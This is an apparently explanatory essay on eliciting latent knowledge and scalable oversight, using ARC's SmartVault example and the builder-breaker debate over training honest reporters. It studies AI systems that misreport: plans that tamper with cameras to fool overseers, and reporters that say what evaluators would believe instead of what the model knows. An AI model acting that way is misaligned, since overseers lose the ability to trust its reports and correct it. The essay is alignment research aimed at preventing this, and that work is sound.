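# Whether eliciting latent knowledge can be solved without scalable oversight of complicated model reasoning

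## The problem of honest answers and the problem of complicated reasons

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to truthfully answer questions about what it knows, even when people cannot check the answers. Scalable oversight is a family of methods, most of them using AI help, for judging AI work that people could not judge unaided. Both concern AI systems that know or can do more than the people in charge of them, and researchers often discuss them together. But a solution to ELK would give people an honest answer to a question, while scalable oversight would give them a sound judgement of a piece of work, which usually requires understanding some of the reasons behind it.

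It might be possible to solve one of these problems without solving the other. An AI could be completely honest about what happened and still have reasons too long or too strange for anyone to follow. Whether this is possible, and how useful it would be, depends on details that are easiest to see in a small example.

### The SmartVault

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of making AI systems do what their operators intend. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. Its many sensors and moving parts can work together to stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery, so an AI operates it.

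That AI is built around a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out a given sequence of actions. The system tries out many sequences, a model trained on human judgements scores the predicted videos, and the vault carries out the sequence whose video scores highest. Some sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but others involve so many movements that nobody can tell what they do, and people can judge those only by the predicted video.

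A picture of the diamond in place is weak evidence that it is safe, because some action sequences may swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera, and those would earn the same approval as a sequence that really kept the thief out. More cameras help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a capable enough planner might get round any particular set, and because an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard the diamond against the vault's own AI is already in a bad position.

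Their alternative starts from what the predictor must compute to forecast correctly. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief puts a screen in front of the lens, something in its computation must have registered the screen. The predictor "knows" about the tampering in roughly this sense. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of knowledge and argue that the cases they care about are clear enough without one. The knowledge is latent because the predictor outputs only a video, and the video looks fine.

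So they add a reporter, trained to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. The owner could ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and reject any plan where the answer is no. People can train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and anyone watching can tell what happened, and hope it keeps answering honestly in the hard ones.

### Two reporters that pass the same training

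Unfortunately, that training could produce at least two very different reporters. A direct translator puts what the predictor knows into human terms, while a human simulator reports what a human would conclude from the visible evidence.

If the thief with the screen leaves no clue on camera, the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The predictor may have no variable for "the diamond". Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing one that records what sits at each point in space. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault, in the robber's pack or out of the country, as a human would describe it. It finds the diamond in the pack and answers no. The human simulator takes only the earlier footage, the list of actions and the predicted footage from the predictor, and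 works out what a person would make of them. It answers yes because the footage shows a diamond and the actions mean nothing to a person.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | "Yes, it is there" | "Yes, it is there" |
| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | "No, it is gone" | "No, it is gone" |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | "No, it is gone" | "Yes, it is there" |

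The two reporters differ only in the bottom row, which the people labelling the training data would also get wrong. Both reporters score equally well on the easy cases, but where the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. If training produces the human simulator, the owner has gained nothing, because the search will again favour any plan that would fool a person.

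The worry in the vault example also applies to language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates it for a model whose internal features may track the truth while its outputs are tuned to what an evaluator can observe.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since put the problem into formal terms, and their distinction between truthfulness and honesty is worth having early. An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it reports the value that the AI itself considers most probable. For a question about some variable Y, the answer y is honest when

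Pr(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the AI observes), for every possible value y′,

where the probabilities come from the AI's own model of the world, which may be wrong. An AI that does not know its wind gauge has jammed can honestly report a calm day in the middle of a gale. ELK is about honesty in this sense, so solving it would not make an AI right about everything.

Friedl and colleagues also specify that "latent" knowledge is knowledge the people asking lack. Sometimes they lack it because the AI has more data. But a drone and its operator may receive the same laser measurements. The drone can infer from them the shape and distance of everything around it, while the operator cannot interpret them. Giving people more raw data would not help in that case.

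### Judging work that people cannot judge alone

Scalable oversight addresses a different problem, which is how people can judge work that is too hard to check unaided. Developers commonly train language models by asking people to rate outputs and then rewarding the model for producing what they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Google DeepMind's strategy paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. If a second AI looks for flaws and points to a few suspect lines, a lawyer can judge them quickly.

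The paper sets a high standard for such help, which is that people's feedback on an output should be as good as if they understood all the AI's reasons for producing it and could reflect on the decision without limit. Several proposals aim to meet this standard. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Amplification splits a hard question into parts that a person with AI helpers can answer, then combines the answers. Recursive reward modelling trains AIs on simpler tasks with human ratings, then uses those AIs to help people oversee harder tasks.

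These methods mostly depend on the AI giving its reasons in a form that people can evaluate, at least one piece at a time, and it may not always do so. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* allows for reasons that nobody can put into words, because they rest on statistical patterns in a huge dataset or on concepts that a model can learn from experience but that have no short description. Even reasons that can be put into words can still be useless to a judge, for example if an argument is so long that neither side can find the wrong step in it.

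### A world with facts and no reasons

Suppose models report basic facts honestly but cannot explain complicated reasons. A basic fact is something people can already ask about in their own terms, and whose answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what happened. The reasons that lead a model to an action or conclusion are complicated when they are too long or too unfamiliar for people to follow.

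Here the SmartVault's AI will truthfully say that the diamond is gone, if it is. When asked what it did last night, it will truthfully say that it altered the camera. But if the owner asks why some enormous sequence of movements keeps thieves out, the AI can't give an answer that anyone will understand, even though it is not holding anything back. No arrangement of debaters and helpers will change that, because the reason the plan works is beyond human understanding.

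Cotra described a similar case in the discussion under ARC's announcement of the 2021 report. A robber might use complicated new technology to steal the diamond and hack the camera, and people might not understand much of what happened even if the AI tried to explain it. Cotra still counted this as a case ELK should handle, because people understand what it means for the diamond to be gone. An owner who hears that the diamond would be gone can reject the plan without learning how the theft would work.

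The assumption is stronger than it looks. "The diamond is gone" is a short sentence, but the reasons for it may involve a vast number of internal variables that nobody can read. People in the hypothetical world get the answer without those reasons, so they can't check the argument for it. They can trust the answer only if they already have grounds to trust the method that produced the reporter, whether that is a training method or a way of reading the model's internals. Finding such a method is the hard part, and the hypothetical assumes it has already been found.

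The assumption is otherwise modest. An honest AI can still be mistaken, and it doesn't have to mention a danger that nobody has asked about. It also doesn't have to teach people new concepts or rule on borderline cases, which is what Christiano and colleagues mean by "narrow" elicitation.

Nobody knows how likely explanation is to fail, but some of the people closest to the problem take the possibility seriously. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the organisation's returning executive director guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. That estimate covers more than failed explanations. However, according to the post, even people who are optimistic about monitoring AI systems typically expect it to fail at some point, when humans with advisers they cannot trust are unable to recognise malicious behaviour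 even if someone points it out. This situation closely resembles the bad half of the hypothetical world.

### Three questions that people run together

Discussions of ELK and oversight tend to slide between three questions:

1. Would better oversight produce ELK?
2. Can anyone reach ELK without better oversight?
3. Would ELK alone be enough to use a powerful AI safely?

Christiano and colleagues argue that better oversight might not solve ELK, even if debate and amplification work about as well as anyone could hope. These methods could help people grade the reporter's answers and reward the honest ones. But the reporter could still learn to copy what the best-assisted humans would conclude, and so miss a theft that exploits something even those humans can't understand.

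In a related result, Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce an AI that predicts the evaluators' verdict rather than one that answers honestly, even if the evaluators make no mistakes during training. This can happen when the evaluators would make mistakes in situations outside training and the training method does not favour any AI over others that are equally capable on the training cases. Under these conditions an honest AI is possible but not guaranteed. The theorem does not apply to a method that looks inside the model and manages to favour honest AIs over equally capable dishonest ones.

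Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) may also help with scalable oversight. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats an approach similar to ELK as a way to achieve oversight, because a person who can ask a reporter about anything the AI knows can give accurate feedback. On this view, good judgement follows from honest answers, at least for work whose merits depend on things a person can ask about.

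Even if better oversight would not be enough for ELK, it might still be necessary. For instance, people might need AI help just to label the training cases, in which case ELK would be impossible without scalable oversight. The alternative is to find something in the model itself that distinguishes an honest reporter. ARC has dropped most of its 2021 proposals and is instead looking for a mathematical kind of explanation of a network's behaviour that computers could find and use automatically. If that worked, people would not have to read the explanation or follow the model's reasons. ARC itself considers success unlikely, and *Returning to ARC* puts the chance of reaching the organisation's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

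Whether ELK alone would be enough depends mostly on what people could do with honest answers. Christiano and colleagues see a good chance that answers to simple questions would let people deploy powerful AI safely. They argue that people can put off the hard questions about what they want as long as AI systems keep them safe and leave them room to grow wiser, and that people can already ask in plain words whether they are alive and well. But one plan they sketch for turning such answers into a reward for an AI uses amplification, with assisted humans scoring predicted futures. Amplification is one of the methods that has failed in the hypothetical world, so it is not obvious how much of the plan would still work there.

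It is easier to defend the weaker claim that safety arguments built on honesty need a solution to ELK. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes an AI design meant to be safe because it is honest. The paper addresses the objection that guarantees about honest outputs are of little use if the outputs need not reflect what the model believes. The design meets part of this objection by making the model express its reasoning about hidden variables in explicit sentences, but the paper concedes that ELK is not fully resolved.

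A person can hold almost any combination of answers to the three questions. For example, someone might think that debate will never yield an honest reporter, that research on model internals will, and that people who got honest answers about diamonds would still be unable to judge a thousand-page plan for the economy. Christiano and colleagues found two main hopes among people who expect alignment to work out in practice. Some expect ELK to be easy even for extremely capable AIs. Others expect to rely on weaker AIs, whose tasks break down into pieces that people can understand, and to use those AIs to help find a better approach. In the hypothetical world, the hope about ELK is fulfilled, at least for basic facts, but people can't rely on understandable pieces once the reasons become complicated.

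## Which questions count as basic facts

How much people could learn in the hypothetical world depends on which questions count as being about basic facts. If very few do, honest answers are of little use. If nearly all do, the AI's reasons are also basic facts, and the oversight problem is solved by definition.

The definition of a basic fact follows an appendix on "narrow elicitation" in ARC's 2021 report (Christiano et al.). A question counts if people can already ask it and its answer would be clear to anyone who knew the full story, even if the person asking doesn't. For example, the SmartVault's owner may have no way to find out where the diamond is, but the question counts because anyone who had followed the theft would give the same answer.

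This excludes any important events that are too unfamiliar for people to ask about. The AI may attribute such events to chance, which here means everything that people do not model and treat as noise. Borderline cases are also excluded. If a robber quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off, the diamond has clearly been stolen. If someone replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years, it is harder to say what has happened, and a wrong answer would not count against the reporter.

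Ambitious elicitation would drop these limits. An ambitious reporter might have to tell people that something they would object to had influenced their decisions, even if they could not recognise the influence on inspection. It might also have to answer "How good are the consequences of this action?", and the answer could depend on ideas nobody has had yet, such as how to tell whether an alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the approaches in their report could achieve this. They aim for the narrow version, partly because they think it may be enough for safety.

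### What a solution has to do

The report's problem statement starts from an ordinary model that someone has trained for some task, such as predicting video. A solution to ELK supplies a modified model that does the same task and can then answer a question in plain language, along with a way to train it that needs a similar amount of computation. The solution succeeds if:

1. the modified model runs in about the same time as the original;
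2. it does the original task about as well when nobody asks it anything;
3. when someone asks it a question, it gives no answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

The requirements on speed and performance exist because people would have a strong incentive to deploy the original model if the honest one were much slower or weaker. The requirement on answers is weaker than a requirement to tell the truth, because a model can give a wrong answer and still pass if it has no better answer available. It can also answer a borderline question either way, because it doesn't unambiguously know that either answer is worse.

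Almost everything here rests on the word "know". In place of a definition, Christiano and colleagues list signs that together would be strong evidence of knowledge. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake and the reporter says the diamond is still there. Several of the signs concern the question:

- It is about something out in the world, and it has the same plain meaning here as in the training cases.
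- The two possible answers are very different.
- The diamond's location has visible effects, which the owner roughly understands.
- The AI understands how people use the word "diamond", well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases, and it answers correctly when people can see for themselves.

The other conditions concern the model. The best forecast in the task it was trained on has to depend on the diamond's location. Some feature of the model's computation has to track that location, and the tracking has to be part of why the forecasts are good. Finally, in this case, the feature has to make the model's output score clearly better in the real world, where the diamond is gone, than that output would if the diamond were still there.

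That last sign is awkward to apply. If the alternative is a quiet night when nobody touched the diamond, the footage looks the same and the forecast scores just as well. To get a difference, we have to imagine that the robbery happened but the swap failed. The report does not say how to choose the alternative in general, and it acknowledges that a model could show every sign and still, intuitively, not know. It says a formal definition is unlikely before someone has solved the problem, and relies on human judgement until then.

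This may not matter much for their purposes, since the methods they examine all fail in cases where hardly anyone would doubt that the model knew. It matters more in the hypothetical world where people have a reporter that works and need to know which of its answers the guarantee covers.

### Five test cases

The report's examples are mostly about why something looks normal. Suppose an AI is running things and the cameras show healthy, contented people. The ordinary explanation is that the AI kept them safe, they went on with their lives, and working cameras recorded it. But the data might not be coming from the cameras, the cameras might be pointing at a moving picture, or the people on screen might be automata or actors who have learned to look happy. In each of these alternatives, the scene looks normal only because somebody worked to make it look that way. Narrow elicitation has to distinguish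 the ordinary explanation from all of them.

In the doppelganger example, the person on camera today looks like the person who was there yesterday because someone has kidnapped the original and substituted a lookalike. Normally, the resemblance would be because people do not change much in a day. The AI does not have to explain how the resemblance came about, which might involve technology nobody has heard of. Christiano and colleagues would even accept "it just happened by chance", but not the answer that this is the same person, looking the same for the usual reason. An honest answer must therefore at least rule out the ordinary explanation when it is false.

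Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and Bob says 7. Tiny machines in his brain caused the choice. The AI may still call it random, because people had no better explanation to begin with, and the machines only replace one kind of chemistry they don't understand with another. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People do have an explanation for this answer, which is that Bob knows it and is inclined to give it honestly. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and is working out what he should say, it would be plainly false to say that he answered because of something he learned at school. People don't know in detail how memory works, but their explanation still refers to something real in Bob's head, which the machine has replaced.

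Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, with no solid objects. This is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the model's concepts do not line up with human ones. The owner of a chair asks the AI whether it is the one they were sitting on a minute ago. If nothing has happened, the AI should say yes, since the owner's explanation for why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05 is that it is the same chair. If someone has switched it for a lookalike, the AI should not say that nothing has happened. If someone has instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, people can argue about whether it is still the same chair, as philosophers do about the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its parts over the years. But the related question of whether the chair looks the same because nobody has done anything to it still has a clear answer, which is no.

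In one hypothetical case, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. Christiano and colleagues would not count a failure here against any method, because the idea of miasma is too vague to support unambiguous statements. They would still prefer the AI to say that miasma was present if ten people fell ill after a party and the overseers could explain such clusters only by miasma, because the clusters have a real cause. If a poisoner was responsible, they would prefer it to say there was no miasma. A question can therefore be about something real even when the theory behind it is wrong. One worry is that the overseers would get an honest yes and go on believing in bad air. People in that world could be similarly mistaken about many subjects without finding out.

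If people ask an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch, the question "Is that really a strawberry?" has no clear answer, because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count. Questions about where it came from are easier, such as whether someone picked it from a plant and whether that plant grew from the seed of another strawberry plant. If the answers keep being yes, the chain ends at a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual, and no one disputes that such a plant was a strawberry plant. If the AI assembled the object by some alien process, it can't truthfully say that the object came from a plant, only that something beyond human understanding happened. The owner can therefore get a clear answer by asking several questions instead of one.

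Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow elicitation, because it lets the AI attribute so much to chance, cannot distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people do not understand. For example, the AI would not have to mention that a person's neurons are full of tiny machines that could affect the person's behaviour but are not doing much yet. Narrow elicitation can still distinguish people who are safe for reasons nobody can follow from people who are dead while the cameras show them smiling.

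### Does the world always settle the answer?

In Cotra's example, a robber steals the diamond with technology nobody understands, but people can still understand that the diamond is gone. ARC, replying to comments on the report, added that it is better to ask whether a particular property is ambiguous than whether a whole situation is. For example, if one room is normal and everything in the next has gone crazy, questions about the normal room are still easy. Real situations would mix the clear and unclear parts more thoroughly.

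In *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, Xu describes a narrow question as one that the state of the world always resolves, such as whether the room contains the diamond. The question has an answer even if people could never tell what it is, for instance because nanobots were filtering everything they saw.

Ramana Kumar objected that these are the same ambiguity. If no possible observation could reveal whether the diamond was there, it is hard to see what makes the answer unambiguous. Kumar allowed that this might depend on what counts as a possible observation, since people might be able to disable the nanobots first. ARC replied that it is easy to construct toy universes in which the diamond definitely stayed in the room but no sequence of human actions would reveal that it had.

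The 2021 report contains a toy universe of roughly this kind. It is based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The people in it see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and from these counts they infer objects, such as one that moves diagonally. Each object is an exact pattern of cells. A question about where the diagonal object will be in four steps has a definite answer, which anyone could read off the grid if they could see it.

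This seems to answer Kumar in principle, but it works because someone outside that universe wrote down which pattern goes with which word, and nobody has done that for diamonds. Charlie Steiner had a similar worry, that what people mean by "the same diamond" depends on how they model the world, and expected trouble if anything optimised hard enough to find the cases where those details matter. Steiner objected to assuming, until something goes wrong, that people are competent at every judgement of interest, but not to the claim that they are competent at some.

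The SmartVault does this sort of optimisation. It searches through many plans, and if the owner rejects every plan that gets a "no", the remaining plans will include any that leave the diamond in a state where "yes" is arguable. The owner may not be able to reject unclear cases too, because the success condition lets the reporter answer either way without saying that a case is unclear. The owner would do better to ask, as with the chair, whether anyone has done anything to the diamond. ARC concedes that it has no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but says it is comfortable with that for now because the known methods fail in clear cases.

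### Four kinds of question about one plan

Suppose the SmartVault's search proposes a plan with several thousand steps. At one point the vault would read the same memory location repeatedly, corrupting nearby memory and freezing the camera's picture. The owner has not approved the plan yet and can ask about it.

| Kind of question | Example | Is it about a basic fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Will the diamond be on the pedestal tomorrow?" | Yes |
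| Action | "Will the vault interfere with the camera?" | Usually |
| Motive | "Is the vault doing this in order to deceive us?" | Often unclear |
| Reasons | "Why would this plan keep thieves out?" | Not if the reasons are complicated |

Questions about outcomes are the safest to count as basic. Christiano and colleagues chose main examples about objective properties of the outside world, not about what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". An outcome question such as "Will the diamond be on the pedestal?" is basic, but one that contains a judgement people have not worked out, such as "Will this turn out for the best?", is not.

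Questions about actions are harder than they look because one action has many true descriptions. If the owner asks what the vault will do at step 3,000, "it will read this memory location again" is an honest answer but tells the owner almost nothing. The example comes from the 2021 report, where the predictor assigns a 49% chance of tampering once this behaviour occurs. A person who notices the behaviour without understanding its significance puts the chance at 1%. A better question is whether the camera will keep showing what is in the room. If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without knowing anything about memory.

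Motives are where the line between facts and reasons really becomes unclear. "Did you do this in order to deceive us?" could mean at least three things:

- **Was the picture false?** This is a basic fact.
- **Did the plan win because the picture was false?** In the SmartVault this has a fairly clear answer. The search keeps the plan whose predicted video scores highest, and a video of an empty pedestal would have scored badly, so the plan won because of the false picture.
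- **Did anything in the system intend to deceive anyone?** The search only compares scores. It has no opinion about what the owner believes, so it is not obvious what a yes or a no would refer to.

Deciding which questions count as basic facts is harder if the AI is a single trained network, with no separate search whose scores people can inspect. In that case, even the question of why the AI chose one plan over others may have no clear answer, or the AI may not know the answer. Xu warns that people can't rely on ELK to ask an AI whether it is being deceptive, "because it might just not know".

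The signs of knowledge suggest why. The predictor keeps track of the diamond because doing so improves its forecasts. It has much less need to track why the search chose a plan, because once the plan is fixed, the footage will be the same whatever the reason. An AI could therefore be wrong about its own motives and still be honest, as Friedl and colleagues define honesty, when it reports its mistaken view. Its answer "No, I wasn't trying to deceive you" might be honest but useless. People in the hypothetical world would usually learn more by dropping "in order to" from the question and asking only whether the picture is false.

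In the hypothetical world, "Why would this plan keep thieves out?" has no understandable answer when the reasons are complicated. But some "why" questions can still have one. "Why does the camera show a diamond?" is close to a central case of narrow elicitation, at least when asked as "Is it because there is a diamond in front of the lens?" The cases of the doppelganger, Bob and the chair are all about whether a familiar explanation is the true one.

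So people still have some access to reasons, because they can propose an explanation and find out whether it is right, provided it is clear enough to have a definite answer. But they can't get an explanation they would never have thought of. If the owner asks whether the plan works by locking the door and the answer is no, the owner learns very little. Asking ten thousand such questions might narrow things down, but only in terms of concepts the owner already has, and that many separate answers are not much easier to follow than the original reasons.

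### Facts that debate may not reach

If basic facts are so simple, why would people need anything beyond debate to learn them? Alex Ray, who works on aligning language models, raised this question in a short post about the SmartVault. Ray imagined two AI barristers, one arguing that the owner should approve a plan and the other that the owner should reject it. The main weakness Ray saw was the obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither its author nor its critic can find. Barnes and Christiano had described this problem in *Debate update*. But the missing fact in the SmartVault did not look obfuscated to Ray, because it was a short, plain piece of information that would change the owner's mind. If a barrister buried it under an argument too tangled to follow, the owner could disbelieve that argument.

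Xu replied that ELK does seek knowledge of a kind that debate can't really handle. The predictor's model of the world may work "just because", with no justification beyond its accurate forecasts. To convince a person that the diamond is in the room, a debater would have to show both that this enormous model describes reality well and that it implies the diamond is there, which takes a long argument. Rejecting every argument the person can't follow doesn't help, because an honest debater needs the long argument too.

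Xu then put the point in terms of two standard classes of problem from computer science. NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time. "Short" and "modest" mean polynomial, which is to say growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much faster. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

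Xu thinks of knowledge in NP or PSPACE as not obfuscated. A footnote in the 2021 report helps explain why PSPACE might be the limit. If a single AI tries to convince a weak judge, polynomial memory is enough to work out the most convincing thing it could say. So the AI can only convince the judge of things that someone with polynomial memory could verify.

ELK can go beyond that limit. A person's judgement might depend on a polynomial-sized piece of an exponential-sized computation, with no polynomial-sized proof that it is the correct piece. Other pieces of the same size would lead the person to a different judgement.

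Suppose someone printed out everything the predictor computed. The printout would be far too long to read, but one page shows the diamond in a robber's bag. A forger produces another page that shows the diamond on the pedestal. The owner can read either page in a minute and would act differently depending on which one they believed, but there is no quick way to tell which page came from the printout.

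Ray wondered whether ELK would then count as solved if the AI produced any page that led the owner to the right verdict, even one that had nothing to do with the theft. Ray thought it was impossible to require pages that were both relevant and comprehensible and still cover the cases where debate fails. Xu answered that the human asks for particular pieces, and the AI should report "what those actually were instead of inventing something else" for every piece the human knows how to ask for. Ray said this was the missing point, having pictured the AI choosing the pieces.

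The correction matters because if the AI chose the page, someone would have to check that it was relevant. When the owner asks where the diamond is, the owner has already decided what is relevant, and the AI only has to be honest. However, the owner asks in English, and the predictor may contain nothing labeled "diamond". The reporter still has to find the right page, and there is no short proof that it has.

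In another of these posts, collected under the title *Giving Newcomb's Problem to Infosec Nerds*, Ray calls ELK essentially a failure mode for the approaches to factored cognition that had interested Ray, and perhaps for factored cognition in general. Factored cognition means splitting thinking into small tasks, as amplification does. The worry makes sense in the printout example, where every page is easy to read but there are too many for any team to check.

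An answer can therefore be short even when its justification is long. Debate might fail to establish where the diamond is, even though an honest reporter could answer in one word. That makes the hypothetical world coherent, but it does not explain how to build the reporter. Anyone who trains it by grading its answers will sometimes see the same two pages as the owner and have to decide which one to reward.

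## Training on answers that people can check, alone or with AI help

If graders sometimes reward the wrong answer, the obvious remedy is to improve the grading. Christiano and colleagues consider four ways to do this, starting with questions that anyone could grade and ending with graders who have learned as much as they can of what the AI knows. For each, they find a way that training could still produce a dishonest reporter.

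They search for these failures by playing a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can reply that the situation makes no sense or that the training would still work there. If the reply fails, the builder has to propose a new strategy. The breaker doesn't have to show that the bad outcome is likely, so a strategy can lose this game and still work in practice.

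In the breaker's usual test case, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Inference means using the known values of some variables to calculate how probable each value of the others is. One variable in the predictor's net might be the voltage on a wire, and one in the owner's might be whether the diamond is in the room. To make a forecast, the predictor fills in the earlier footage and the planned actions, infers everything else, and outputs the probabilities for the later footage.

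Real networks are messier than this, but Christiano and colleagues think it would be strange for a training method to work on realistic networks and fail on a tidy one. They suspect that the messiness makes honesty harder to train.

### From easy questions to trick questions

The simplest strategy is to train the reporter only on easy cases. The reporter is an extra output on the predictor, so it can use everything the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues find it initially plausible that this would be enough, because the most natural way to answer a question may be to translate information the predictor already has.

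But the human simulator, which in this test case runs the owner's Bayes net on the footage, passes the same training. In one sense it is more natural to learn, since the labels came from people who drew conclusions from the footage.

The builder needs cases where the people watching would be wrong but somebody else knows the truth. One way is to have a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the others, and then label the footage. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer gets the case wrong, while a direct translator gets it right as long as the predictor detected the tampering.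 Occasionally the operator will fool the predictor too, and training will then penalise the direct translator for accurately translating the predictor's wrong conclusion.

However, a person could still follow the operator's trick. The breaker therefore imagines a reporter that reasons with human concepts but much more thoroughly than any person, as if the observer had checked all hundred weaknesses. Perfect inference of this kind would take too much computation, but the reporter only has to do the best it can. If it misses only tricks that the predictor also misses, the direct translator will give the same wrong answers, and honesty will no longer have an advantage on any case in the training data.

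The difference shows up once the real SmartVault AI takes over. It might use a fact about transistors that no human knows to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to everyone. A reporter limited to human concepts can't represent the attack, however much computation it uses, and will report that the diamond is safe.

### Teaching people what the AI knows

If the gap lies in what people understand, AI assistants might close it. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. Assistants could speed this up. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling are meant to keep the assistants trustworthy. An operator who had learned from such assistants could devise attacks that no unaided person would think of, and label them correctly.

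When Christiano and colleagues consider scalable oversight, they make assumptions in its favor. They set aside all doubts about whether anyone can train the AI assistants safely, and assume that the assistants do science well and describe the results honestly, as far as their abilities, time and resources allow.

The breaker answers that there is no particular reason to expect gradient descent and science to reach the same knowledge for the same effort. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, changes the network's numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. It arrived at the predictor's Bayes net because that net explained the data well. Science, by contrast, improves the human net through changes that people understand.

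AlphaFold, for example, is an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might cost much less than training a model that can also explain, step by step, why a particular protein folds as it does. People could then have excellent predictors of biology and understand nothing about them except that their predictions come true.

In that case, the budget runs out before the assistants have taught people everything the predictor knows. The concern is then a reporter that reasons with the best understanding of the world people could have reached within the budget. Neither the people nor their assistants would catch its mistakes in training, because they would have reached the same conclusions themselves. It fails when the vault exploits something that even this improved understanding doesn't cover.

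### Letting predictions choose the concepts

If gradient descent is so efficient, perhaps people can apply something like it to their own beliefs. Imitative generalization is a speculative proposal for doing this, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Define a large space of changes that people could make to their picture of the world.
2. Train a model to estimate what people, with AI help, would predict after making any given change.
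3. Search for the change that leads to the best predictions.

Nobody has to discover the change through ordinary research first. If the method works, people get the best picture of the world they can find with their computing budget, which may be much better than the best they could reach by doing science on the same budget. A person could then use that picture to operate the vault and label what happened.

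The search selects only for good predictions, so it may not preserve the ideas people already use. The builder hopes it will add to those ideas without disturbing them, for instance by teaching people how transistors behave while leaving "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the net that predicts best may have no variable for a diamond. People who adopted it could forecast the footage very well and have no idea how to answer "Is the diamond in the room?" This ontology mismatch defeats imitative generalization even if the method has no other faults.

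The easiest mismatches to imagine between an AI's concepts and people's come from physics, where an AI might model the world as atoms or strings while people think in terms of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues doubt that such a deep physical mismatch is very likely. They also give the example of an AI that makes long-range forecasts from alien principles about memes and sociology, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about mismatches too messy to describe in terms of levels. They could recognise some of the computations in the large language models of 2021, but quite a lot were unrecognisable to them.

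People might still recover from this. Suppose aliens who simulate our universe gave us the simulation's code and the program that turns it into a video of us walking around and talking. We might find the part of the code that corresponds to a chair in only a few years, even if discovering the simulation's rules through science might have taken tens of thousands, because the right answer could be obvious once somebody found it.

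Christiano and colleagues want more than "could be obvious". They want a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence for any net they might receive, and they don't have one. Without one, people still have no reliable way to get answers out of a net that makes excellent predictions. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether this problem made up 50% or 5% of what remained of ELK.

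### How much depends on cost

A limit on computation matters much more to some of these counterexamples than to others.

| Source of the labels | What can go wrong | Would unlimited computation help? |
|---|---|---|
| People watching easy cases | The reporter copies them | Not by itself |
| The person who operated the vault | The reporter reasons thoroughly with human concepts | Not by itself |
| People who learn from AI assistants | The reporter knows only what people could learn within the budget | Perhaps |
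| People who adopt the net that predicts best | The net has no diamonds in it, so people cannot label them | Perhaps, because science might then be enough |

The argument against debate and amplification therefore depends on a spending limit, which seems an odd reason to reject a vault. The diamond's owner isn't competing with anyone, so if a vault built on debate costs several times as much as a neighbour's but keeps the diamond safe, the owner can simply pay for it. A sensible owner would also insist on enough computation for the reporter to keep up with the predictor. Or the owner could refuse to let an unexplained search choose the plans, and have AIs debate each plan before it is carried out.

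The reply is that the vault stands for AI systems that competing companies and governments build, and a much more expensive honest AI would probably lose out to its competitors. This limit on cost applies mainly to the predictor. If training a reporter costs a tenth as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost adds only another tenth of the predictor's cost, which a developer could probably afford. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts could cost much more, because it might rule out the most efficient ways of reasoning.

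Debating each plan has a different drawback, which is that the owner has to give up any plan that nobody can justify in a debate. An owner willing to do that could more simply train the model to predict what people would predict instead of what will actually happen. Science and debate could still improve those predictions, but the predictions would include only what people and their assistants could work out.

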